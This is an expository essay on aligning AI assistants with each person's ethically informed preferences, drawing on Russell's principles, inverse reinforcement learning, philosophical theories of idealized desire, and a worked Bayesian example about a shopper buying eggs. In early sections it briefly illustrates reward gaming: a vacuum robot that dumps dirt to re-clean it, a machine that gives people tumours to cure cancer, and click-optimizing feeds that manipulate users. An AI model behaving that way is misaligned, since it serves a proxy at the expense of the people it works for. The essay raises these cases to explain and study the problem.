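# Aligning AI by Learning Each Person's Ethically Informed Preferences

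## The proposal and the ideas behind it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or as people have good reason to want. Any attempt needs a target for the system's behavior to match. One proposal uses the values of the individual the system serves. The assistant starts out uncertain about those values. It gathers evidence from what the person does, asks for and says about right and wrong, and acts for that person on its best estimate so far.

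"Values" here includes moral ones. Someone may want cheap groceries and also believe that animals should not suffer for them. An assistant that learns only the wish for cheap groceries serves that person badly by their own standards. The proposal therefore aims to learn ethically informed preferences, meaning what a person would prefer after giving due weight to moral considerations. Much of the technical groundwork comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues there.

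### Preferences, rewards and policies

A preference is one person's ranking of one option or outcome above another, such as tea above coffee or a short commute above a large flat. People also rank gambles, since they seldom know what a choice will lead to. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, therefore writes of preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", where each lottery is a set of possible futures, each with its own probability. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when numbers can represent such rankings. The person's preferences must meet certain consistency conditions; for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If the conditions hold, one can give every state of the world a number and describe the person as choosing whatever maximizes the expected number (the average, weighted by probability).

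AI researchers borrowed the idea of using numbers to represent what someone is trying to achieve. A reward function is a rule that assigns such a number to each situation or action. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, where an agent is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to find a policy by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

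The board game Go shows why this is attractive. It has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, so nobody could write out a good policy by hand, but the reward function fits on one line, giving a point for a win and nothing for a loss. The programmer writes that line and the computer finds the policy. Russell calls this division of labour, in which people set the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, the standard model of AI.

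### When people write the objective themselves

Outside board games, a reward function is very hard to write. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case about a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. It earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. This happens without any malfunction, because the reward function rewards the act of cleaning rather than the clean floor the owner wanted.

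*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warned that a machine may pursue a goal that differs from what people want. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He described checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training, and he thought such programs would soon work out strategies faster than people could follow them. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped. He also imagined a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

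Wiener observed that magic in folk tales is literal-minded in the same way. In W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. People still cite the article for Wiener's resulting warning that if we cannot step in once a machine has started, we need to check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener feared machines too fast to stop in time, because a wrong purpose in a slow machine with a reachable switch is only a nuisance.

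Researchers today more often tell the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In Russell's version, reported in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, Midas turns his daughter to gold and nearly starves. Adding exceptions to the wish would not be enough, because designers can forbid only what they have thought of, and nobody can think of everything a more intelligent system might come up with. Russell gives the example of a machine ordered to cure cancer, which might give everyone tumours so as to have more chances of finding a cure.

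Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a more general reason in a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences*. Goodhart's law, from social science, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes an objective. Test scores, for example, are informative about intelligence until someone sets out to raise them. Hadfield-Menell argued that any objective a programmer can write down directly will probably only correlate with what people want, and that a powerful system will break that correlation.

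Much of this case rests on fables and toy examples. Russell's main real-world example, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is social media, where algorithms optimized for clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable than by showing them what they like. His only citation for the claim about manipulation is a magazine article he co-wrote, which is weak support, and he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. But the logical point about incomplete objectives does not depend on this example.

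### Russell's three principles

If people cannot write the objective down, perhaps a machine can learn it. Russell set out three principles for building such machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

Under this proposal, "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The assistant has no goals of its own, and it does not copy the person's goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an assistant that watches someone in the morning. It should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not end up wanting coffee itself.

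"The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." This means that the assistant considers a range of possible reward functions, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Russell regards this uncertainty as the neglected part. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a system could be unsure about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they continued to assume that it knew its objective perfectly. Russell also points out that if no further evidence could ever arrive, the assistant might as well average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal. Uncertainty changes its behavior only because it can learn more, which gives it a reason to ask questions, hold off on acting, and let the person correct it or switch it off.

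Russell holds that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." He defines behaviour broadly in *If We Succeed*, including choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and even social structures. A command is evidence of what a person wants, but not conclusive evidence. As he told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, "What we ask for is evidence for what we really want." When Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, an assistant reasoning this way would have inferred that he wanted only certain objects to change.

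Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Its cooperative form is a game in which the person and the assistant are both scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows at the start. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which presents a theory of assistants that act without waiting for an order, still uses the cooperative game as a reference point, but adds that an assistant must also form a view of the person's condition and of how the person interprets the situation.

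In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) distinguishes specifying an AI system's goals from getting the system to adopt them. Learning what a person values helps with specification, but a system could have an excellent model of someone's values and still be driven by something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore conflate two problems and go too far when they write that misalignment comes entirely from the gap between what the person knows and what the machine knows, and that if we could characterize the right reward function, we could program it in.

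### A moral code, pooled ratings or one person

Russell's principles speak of human preferences without saying whose. Developers have at least three quite different answers open to them.

Developers could write a fixed moral code and build it into every copy of the system. Anyone could then read the code and check the system's conduct against it, but it would be hard to agree on what the code should contain. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels recounts an exchange with Russell about this problem. As editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, Gardels had written that no single conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples. Russell replied that he knew of nobody in the field who planned to install one. He pointed to a passage in his book that describes "putting in values" as exactly the mistake to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be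 catastrophic.

Developers could instead pool the judgments of many people, so that nobody has to write out a moral code. This is a standard way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Raters compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward function to their comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model until its answers score well. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) connects the approach with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and with the hope of maximizing people's total well-being.

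However, pooling ratings discards the record of who preferred what. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may prioritize holistic care and speaking up for the patient while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. This difference disappears when their ratings are combined. The resulting model is not neutral either. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a language model aligned more readily with values concerned with more than oneself than with values about getting ahead. Giving the model a value profile, a measured record of how important each of a set of values is to one person, improved alignment with both kinds, but the model still aligned less well with some priorities than with others.

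That experiment already belongs to the remaining answer, which is to learn the values of each person separately. Russell proposes that machines predict, for every individual, "which life that person would prefer", with billions of such models if need be. He does not think this too much to ask, given that Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles when he was writing. (Those profiles only had to be good enough to run Facebook, and predicting which life someone would prefer is a much taller order.)

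The best argument for aligning an assistant with one person's ethically informed preferences is that people disagree about morality and will go on disagreeing. Such an assistant can work without the disagreement being settled. Two neighbours can have assistants that shop, donate and plan holidays quite differently, each following the convictions of the person who has to live with the result. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* notes that pooled or centrally written objectives risk imposing the values of a model's makers on everyone who uses it.

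There is also some evidence that individual moral preferences are regular enough to learn. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers fitted a small neural network to twenty decisions from each respondent. It predicted that respondent's other decisions correctly about 82 percent of the time when the respondent had to choose, and about 76 percent when indecision was allowed. Language models given the same twenty examples in their instructions improved little or not at all. The task was narrow and the models date from 2025, but the result suggests that the twenty decisions contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

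Li also sees failings in pooled ratings but would instead align systems with the norms of a particular role or setting, worked out among everyone with a stake in it. Personal alignment has its own dangers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* acknowledges that the profile that lets an assistant give someone fitting advice would also let others write messages to persuade that person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that people form their preferences partly through dealing with such systems, so an assistant could satisfy someone by changing what that person wants.

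Supporters also accept limits on personal alignment, which in effect bring back a small fixed ethical code. The 2025 survey places personal alignment within universal ethical boundaries, and Russell told Gardels that your right to life outweighs anyone's religious belief that requires killing you.

The proposal goes further than Russell does on one point. He prefers the term "preferences" because he means the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and he says the goal is not to equip machines with ethics to resolve moral dilemmas. An assistant that follows a person's ethically informed preferences has a harder job, because it must find out which of those preferences are moral convictions and how much they weigh against the person's other preferences.

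### Mara and the eggs

A hypothetical shopper, Mara, has told her assistant that she cares about farm animals. The assistant can also see from her grocery receipts that she buys the cheapest eggs in the shop week after week, and these come from caged hens. She now asks it to take over the weekly order, so it has to decide which eggs to buy.

Perhaps she does not care about the hens and was only repeating what people commonly say. In that case, the cheapest eggs are the right ones. But the picture of a meadow on the carton may have misled her about how the hens live. If so, her purchases reflect a false belief, and the most useful thing the assistant can do is tell her the truth.

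Mara may care a good deal about hens but be short of money and have to put the rent first. Li mentions constrained circumstances and trade-offs with other values as reasons people's actions fail to match what they value. If money is the reason, the assistant should keep buying the cheap eggs for now and reconsider when her pay goes up.

Or she may act against her own judgment. She knows about the cages, can afford better eggs, and thinks she ought to pay the difference, but she buys the cheap carton anyway and is annoyed with herself afterwards.

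Psychologists have studied the gap between what people say and what they do, called the attitude-behaviour gap, since the 1930s. A machine that ignores it will make odd mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. An observer who assumes that people always choose what they want would have to conclude that the player preferred to lose. By the same reasoning, an assistant that looked only at Mara's receipts would conclude that she doesn't care about hens. Relying only on what she says is no safer, since the assistant might then spend money she needs for the rent.

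More evidence would help with most of this. The assistant could look at what she buys after a pay rise, or ask her whether she knows what the label means. But if she is acting against her own judgment, even complete information about her would not settle which eggs to order, because someone has to decide whether her habit or her regret is the better guide to what she prefers.

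## What makes a preference ethically informed

An assistant that followed Mara's habit would keep ordering the caged eggs, while one that followed her regret would pay for better ones. To choose between them, its designers must decide what the assistant should match. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six candidates, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists as instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Ethically informed preferences are not on this list, but they are easiest to define by comparison with the items on it.

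### Six targets and one shopping list

Suppose Mara types "the usual order, please." An assistant aligned with her instructions places that order, even if she is away that week or the price of eggs has tripled. An assistant aligned with her expressed intentions works out that she meant food for the week at roughly the normal price, and checks with her before paying triple. But Mara was probably not thinking about hens when she typed the message, so she had no intention about them for the assistant to discover.

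A person's revealed preferences are the ones their choices show. An assistant that follows them buys Mara caged eggs because she has bought caged eggs every week. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people on average conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through their past choices than through a written prompt, largely because they had trouble putting their preferences into words, though results varied widely between people. However, the assistant can predict well what Mara will buy without knowing whether she would be right to go on buying it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". An adaptive preference is one that someone has scaled down to fit poor circumstances.

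An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they were well informed and reasoned without error. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Ron actually prefers B, but his informed preference is for medicine A, which would work. If the meadow on the carton misled Mara, her assistant should go by what she would choose if she knew about the cages. If she already knows about them, her informed preference gives the assistant much less guidance.

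An assistant aligned with Mara's interests does what is best for her, regardless of what she wants. Caged eggs feed her about as well as free-range ones and leave more money for rent, so the assistant buys caged eggs, or perhaps fewer eggs and more vegetables. It considers the hens only if their treatment affects how well Mara's life goes.

An assistant aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, and Gabriel allows either the individual or society to define this. Mara's own values imply that the assistant should buy the better eggs once she can afford them. If society's values are used instead, the answer depends on where she lives, since some countries have banned battery cages and others allow them.

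### Whose morality counts

"Ethically informed preference" has no settled definition. The phrase combines two of Gabriel's alignment targets, informed preferences and values. It refers to how a particular person would rank options under better conditions, which include giving moral considerations their due weight.

A preference can be ethically informed without any change of taste. Mara can prefer free-range eggs without enjoying them more. The psychologist Paul Rozin (1997) found that moral vegetarians were more disgusted by meat than health vegetarians were, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods. But they liked meat about as much as the health vegetarians did, which Rozin had not predicted. An assistant that looks for moral convictions only in what people enjoy will therefore miss some.

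The dispute is over what determines how much weight is due. On what might be called the own-convictions reading, it is the person's own view. Mara's ethically informed preference is whatever she would prefer if she gave the hens as much weight as she thinks they deserve. On the outside-standard reading, a moral standard determines the weight, whether or not the person accepts it.

The two readings can lead to different results for a neighbour who has thought about hens and concluded that their suffering does not matter. On the own-convictions reading, his ethically informed preference is for the cheap eggs. If the outside standard gives weight to animals, his ethically informed preference may be for the expensive ones, although he would deny having it.

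It is odd to call that preference his. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the goals we use to judge how well someone's life is going must not be "completely alien" to that person's own. Someone also has to write the outside standard, which raises the same problem as deciding who writes a fixed moral code. The own-convictions reading avoids this problem and lets assistants serve people who disagree about morality. But "ethically" then describes only where a preference comes from, so an ethically informed preference can be a bad one.

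The assistant could also take a position in between, correcting a person's convictions using only facts and the person's other convictions. The neighbour may believe that it is cruel to hurt a dog to save a little money. If the assistant compared this case with that of the hens, he might change his mind about hens or find a difference between hens and dogs that satisfies him.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic. If that is right, an assistant needs to know why Mara ranks one egg carton above another, not just that she does. It could use her reasons to decide what to do about leather shoes, which it couldn't do from the ranking alone.

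### Ranking one's own desires

In a 1971 essay on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to distinguish a person's habits from what they endorse. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as save money on eggs. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to concentrate on one's work, an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

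Frankfurt's main example is an unwilling drug addict, who wants to take the drug, also wants not to, and wants to act on the second desire. A wanton, in Frankfurt's sense, has the same conflict but no preference about which desire he acts on. When the unwilling addict gives in, he can say he was moved by "a force other than his own", in a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College. Mara, annoyed with herself over the cheap carton, is in a milder version of his position because she wants to act on her concern for the hens.

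Frankfurt was writing about free will, and he noted that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance. For example, someone may want their ambition to overcome their love of sleep. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority over the rest. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire, after which no further ranking is needed.

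But people can identify with the wrong side. In 1974 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery but believes this is wrong, because he was raised to see it as robbing Jim's owner. Huck resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he cannot, and blames himself for being weak. An assistant that always sided with regret against conduct would help him turn Jim in. So an assistant needs some further reason to side with Mara's regret over her conduct.

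The economist Amartya Sen reached a related idea by criticizing his own discipline. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he objected to using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that anyone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

Sen's alternative is to let people rank whole rankings. Mara could rank eggs strictly by the welfare of the hens, which puts organic free-range eggs at the top and caged ones at the bottom. She could rank them by price, which reverses the list. Or she could compromise by putting barn eggs at the top, because they are better for the hens than caged eggs and cheaper than organic ones. She might think it best to live by the welfare ranking, less good to live by the compromise and worst to live by price. This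 is more useful to an assistant than her ideal alone, because it also shows which ranking to use when the ideal costs too much.

Harsanyi had already divided preferences into two kinds. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, distinguishes a person's subjective preferences from their ethical ones. Subjective preferences are the everyday kind, and they usually favour oneself, one's family and one's friends. Ethical preferences are what the same person would prefer from an impartial standpoint. To reach that standpoint, Harsanyi asks people to imagine that they have an equal chance of being anyone in society. With *n* people, the chance of being any particular one is 1/*n*. If *U*<sub>1</sub> is how well off the first person would be under some arrangement, *U*<sub>2</sub> how well off the second would be, and so on, then someone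 choosing rationally behind this veil would pick the arrangement with the highest value of

*W* = (*U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *U*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*

This is the average level of well-being. It includes the hens only if someone decides to count them among the *n*, and the formula doesn't specify whether to do so. Any two people who agree on who counts, and on how each arrangement would affect everyone, must arrive at the same *W*. Harsanyi's ethical preferences therefore fit the outside-standard reading, even though he presents them as each individual's own. He thought they might have little influence on everyday behavior and would guide people mainly in the rare moments when they made themselves think impartially. If so, an assistant will find few signs of them in a grocery history.

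### Advice from a better-informed self

Second-order desires can be mistaken too. Mara may want to be moved by the words "free range" because she imagines hens wandering a field all day, when many free-range hens spend most of their time in a crowded shed. Some philosophers try to remove such mistakes by asking what an improved version of the person would say.

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Muehlhauser and Williamson explain why the improved version of a person has to give advice rather than set an example. Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up the session times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. If the real person copied the informed version's desires, they wouldn't find out when the film is showing. It makes more sense to ask what the informed version would want for the uninformed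 one.

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends.

Michael Smith, a philosopher who defended a related view in the 1990s, used the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. If the player were calm and sensible, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he is so angry that he would hit his opponent with the racket if he got that close, so a calm version of him would advise him to leave the court.

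Railton's account is about what is good for the person, so it may again leave out the hens. Smith's is about what a person has reason to do, including moral reasons, which is closer to what an assistant would need to find an ethically informed preference. Smith also held that if people reasoned perfectly from full information, they would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. If he were right, the own-convictions reading and the outside-standard reading would ultimately give the same answer, because everyone's fully corrected convictions would match. Many philosophers doubt his claim, which nobody is in a position to test.

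The informed self's advice also has limits. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a fully informed self could not want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. The person must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so the informed self can advise only what it could reliably communicate. Likewise, if an assistant concludes that Mara would buy different eggs if she knew more, it should be able to tell her what she doesn't know.

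### Extrapolating one person's will

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, wanted a version of this idea that an AI system could compute. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. This is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later version, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to these conditions. In that version, the AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would agree.

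Muehlhauser and Williamson focus on the part of the process that deals with one individual, which they call Personal CEV. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky described how it might work. The AI first builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. If the person is about to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water, an accurate model will predict that they drink it. The AI then separates what the person wants for its own sake from what they believe about the world, replaces those beliefs in the model with its own better ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that the person would choose water. The AI can also model the person as deliberating for longer and having accurate knowledge of themselves.

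In Mara's case, the assistant would replace the meadow with the cages in its model of her beliefs, then see what the model predicts she would buy. The difficult step is separating her wants from her beliefs, because many combinations of the two could explain her purchases. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy and hard to extract coherent advice from.

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that Personal CEV has to meet a lower standard than the theories of Railton and others. A definition of what is good for a person must be plausible in every case, so one clear counterexample can refute it. Personal CEV is only a method for finding out what someone values, and a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. This is a fair defence against strange counterexamples, but it does not help if there is no fact about what the extrapolated person would want,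 because the method would then have nothing to approximate.

### Where the idealized self fails

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. For example, a torturer who knows everything about his victims' suffering and makes no mistakes in logic might still carry on. Requiring him to be "vividly informed" by feeling what his victims feel would not necessarily stop him, because a sadist can have a very vivid idea of someone's pain and enjoy it. If "vividly informed" means sharing the pain and minding it, then the definition already contains some of the morality that was supposed to follow from it.

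Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reply that some aims are irrational in themselves, so no fully rational person would have them. A stock example is a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass while his health and friendships deteriorate. But these philosophers disagree about which aims are irrational, and a designer who picked a list would be writing a moral code. Defenders of the own-convictions reading do better to accept Hume's point. Any limits on what an assistant will do for a cruel person must then come from something other than that person's corrected preferences.

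Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, attacked the theories on different grounds and called the approach unworkable. He thinks that nobody can evaluate certain lives without having lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. Someone who had spent forty years in a monastery would be a poor judge of a life in show business, and vice versa. The most plausible repair Sobel could find was amnesia, where the idealized self lives one life, forgets it before living the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it, and the process might drive the idealized self insane.

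Sobel also observes that people's outlooks change, so Mara at thirty and Mara at sixty have different idealized selves, who may give conflicting advice. Finally, an idealized self used to near-perfection might see Mara's ordinary life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that Mara would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and Williamson answer most of this with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing in different ways, and some of these versions vote and trade with one another on what to do. No single version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting and trading provide a way to settle disagreements between ages. They admit that no member of the parliament could compare their own life with all the others, and that if most possible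 lives drove the person mad, picking members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". They are also less sure that the parliament deals with the advice that Mara is better off dead. Yudkowsky replies to that objection that people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, and that an idealized self that recoils from ordinary life is reacting to it as a loss. These reactions are inconsistent, so a coherent extrapolation would have to remove them.

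Voting also has problems. A commenter on the article asked why a parliament should settle how to weigh different versions of one person when it has not settled how to weigh different people. Matthew Adler's 2016 work on combining the moral preferences of idealized advisors draws on social choice theory. In that field, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Designers would have to give up one of the conditions, and the person's own values may not determine which. Harsanyi avoids the vote by counting only a person's present informed preferences. Muehlhauser and Williamson call it ad hoc to favour any one moment, but an assistant taking Mara's grocery order today has an obvious reason to favour her present preferences.

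The forum post *Against Utilitarianism* suggests doing without the imaginary advisors. If people's desires change in regular ways as they learn more, because they respond to things like fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, an assistant could look for those things directly. That would be much simpler, but the assistant would then be close to serving the person's interests rather than their ethically informed preferences.

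How much Sobel's argument matters depends on the decision. The assistant does not need to compare whole lives to find out that Mara would buy other eggs if she had seen the shed. But Russell wants machines to predict which life a person would prefer, and Sobel's argument applies fully to that prediction.

The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) added a worry about authority. A version of Mara who knew from the inside what every possible life was like would have changed so much that the actual Mara might see no reason to listen to her. The natural reply is to idealize less. If the assistant corrects one false belief, Mara is still recognizably herself and can confirm the result. Each further step may make the advice better informed but give her less reason to accept it.

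Even when the steps are small, their order may affect the preference a person ends up with. Suppose Mara first spends a day in a hen shed and then hears from a farmer who would lose his business if cages were banned. She may take his story as an excuse. If she had met the farmer first and liked him, she might have seen the shed as a hard compromise by decent people. She has the same facts either way, and requiring her preference to be "well informed and free of error" doesn't settle which view is right.

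An assistant could act only on conclusions that Mara would reach by most routes, much as CEV leaves out wishes on which people's extrapolations diverge. This would be safe, but the assistant might have little to say on the moral questions where she most needs help. The assistant could also let her choose how to reflect, for instance by reading both sides before she meets anyone. That respects her, though her choice of method will depend on who she already is, and if the assistant decides what she reads, it influences her answer. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and warns that aligning with a snapshot may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. Mara's mood after a visit to the shed would be such a snapshot.

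### A bigot, an addict and a resigned wife

A landlord sincerely believes that people of different religions should not live in the same building. He asks his assistant to sort applications for one of his flats. If he holds this view because he thinks mixed buildings have more crime, the assistant can show him that they do not, and he may change his mind. He may also have convinced himself of the principle to hide a simple dislike of some of the applicants. Harsanyi excludes what he calls spurious preferences, including those that people have talked themselves into through self-deception. Or the landlord may also believe in judging people by their conduct, in which case two of his convictions conflict and he has to think about how to resolve them.

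A few bigots will come through all of this unchanged. The most uncomfortable result of the own-convictions reading is that such a landlord's preference for excluding people counts as ethically informed, even though it fails any decent outside standard. It does not follow that an assistant should carry out his wishes, because how far one person may impose their values on others is a separate question. Calling the preference "ethically informed" should not make anyone more willing to act on it.

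Addiction is an easier case, at least when the addict wants to stop. Harsanyi holds that the only way to learn a drug user's true interests is to learn the user's own well-considered judgment. If an addict concludes after careful thought that he should quit, and shows that he means it, for example by seeking medical help, quitting is his informed preference even though he keeps giving in. If he decides after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that too. A dying patient may reasonably want to keep taking an addictive painkiller, while Freud, in his last illness, refused strong painkillers because he preferred to think clearly, even in great pain.

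An addict who wants to quit for his health has an informed preference, but it is ethically informed only if moral considerations, such as a promise to his children, also shape it. The assistant might treat him the same way in both cases, but from the promise it could infer something about how he would act when his health was not at stake.

The addict also shows that more experience does not always make someone a better judge. Yudkowsky remarks that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he does not want an AI to count this as a reason to give him heroin. His solution is to judge possible future experiences by his current values. That works for heroin, but a person who has never cared about hens may come to care by visiting a shed, and current values would discount that change too. To tell moral growth from corruption, the person needs some view about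 which kinds of change are improvements, and an assistant would have to learn this view as well.

The hardest of the three cases is a woman who has kept house for her husband's family for thirty years. She has never had money of her own and says she wants none. Sen writes that people who have known mostly misfortune, with little opportunity and little hope, may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than people who grew up with more. She may have no false beliefs for the assistant to correct, and her preference passes Frankfurt's test without conflict because she wants to be the sort of person who asks for little. She may even regard asking for little as her duty, and then her resignation counts as a moral achievement under the own-convictions reading.

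The idealized self in Railton's account might disagree with her, since it would vividly understand what it is like to have her own income. An outside standard that gave equal weight to everyone in the household would disagree too. But some people do choose a life of service knowing the alternatives, and an assistant that treated every modest wish as a sign of damage would insult them. The assistant could offer her a small but real alternative, such as a bank account in her own name, and see whether she uses it. It should not conclude from thirty years of choices in which she put herself last that her own welfare matters little to her, because for most of that time she had nothing else to choose.

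## Inferring moral weights from choices

The resigned wife's choices are weak evidence because she had so few options. An observer can learn about a person's values from a choice only by comparing it with the options the person turned down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this comparison mathematically. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function.

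Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the method with economists' models of choice, quotes their two reasons for studying it. Scientists might use it to model how people and animals learn, and engineers could give the inferred reward function to a machine that has to act well in the same domain. Ng and Russell added that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does.

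Inferred weights also carry over better to new situations than copied choices do. An assistant that copied Mara's shopping list would have no way to choose if the shop stopped stocking her usual carton. One that had learned how much she cares about price and how much about hens could choose among whatever was on the shelf. Self-driving car engineers rely on this when they infer a cost function from expert drivers and use it to guide a car in surroundings the demonstrations never covered.

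### From two cartons to 98 percent

The assistant begins with a set of candidate reward functions, one for each possible value of the reward parameter θ, and gives each a starting probability. In Mara's case, θ is the weight she puts on the hens' welfare, measured in the same units as the price. The higher-welfare eggs cost 2 units more than the cheap ones. For simplicity, suppose that her weight is either 0 or 4, and that each has a starting probability of 1/2.

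It also needs a model of how people choose. If people always took the best option, a single cheap carton would settle the matter. A Mara with a weight of 4 would gain 4 − 2 = 2 units by buying the better eggs, so she would never buy the others. But people misread labels and shop in a hurry, and, like Russell's chess player, they blunder. Researchers therefore often assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always:

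*P*(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

The left side is the probability that a person with parameter θ takes the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so calculating the right side for every available action and dividing each result by the total gives the actual probabilities. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. In a task with many steps, such as driving across a city, the value of an action includes the rewards the person can expect later.

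This example sets β to 1 and the value of the cheap eggs to 0. If Mara's weight is 0, the better eggs are worth 0 − 2 = −2 to her, and she buys the cheap ones with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or 0.88. If her weight is 4, the better eggs are worth 4 − 2 = +2, and that probability falls to 1 / (1 + e<sup>2</sup>), or 0.12.

The assistant then watches what she buys and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies each candidate's current probability by the chance of the observed purchase under that candidate, then rescales the results so they add to 1. After she buys one cheap carton, the figures are 0.5 × 0.88 and 0.5 × 0.12, which rescale to 88 and 12 percent. After two, they are 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.88 and 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.387 and 0.007 before rescaling.

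| | Weight 0 (does not care) | Weight 4 (cares) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better eggs to Mara | −2 | +2 |
| Chance that she buys the cheap eggs | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one cheap purchase | 88% | 12% |
| After two cheap purchases | 98% | 2% |

Two shopping trips are enough for the assistant to assign a 98 percent probability that Mara does not care about hens. If she bought one carton of free-range eggs the following week, that probability would fall back to 88 percent, because under these numbers an expensive purchase exactly cancels a cheap one.

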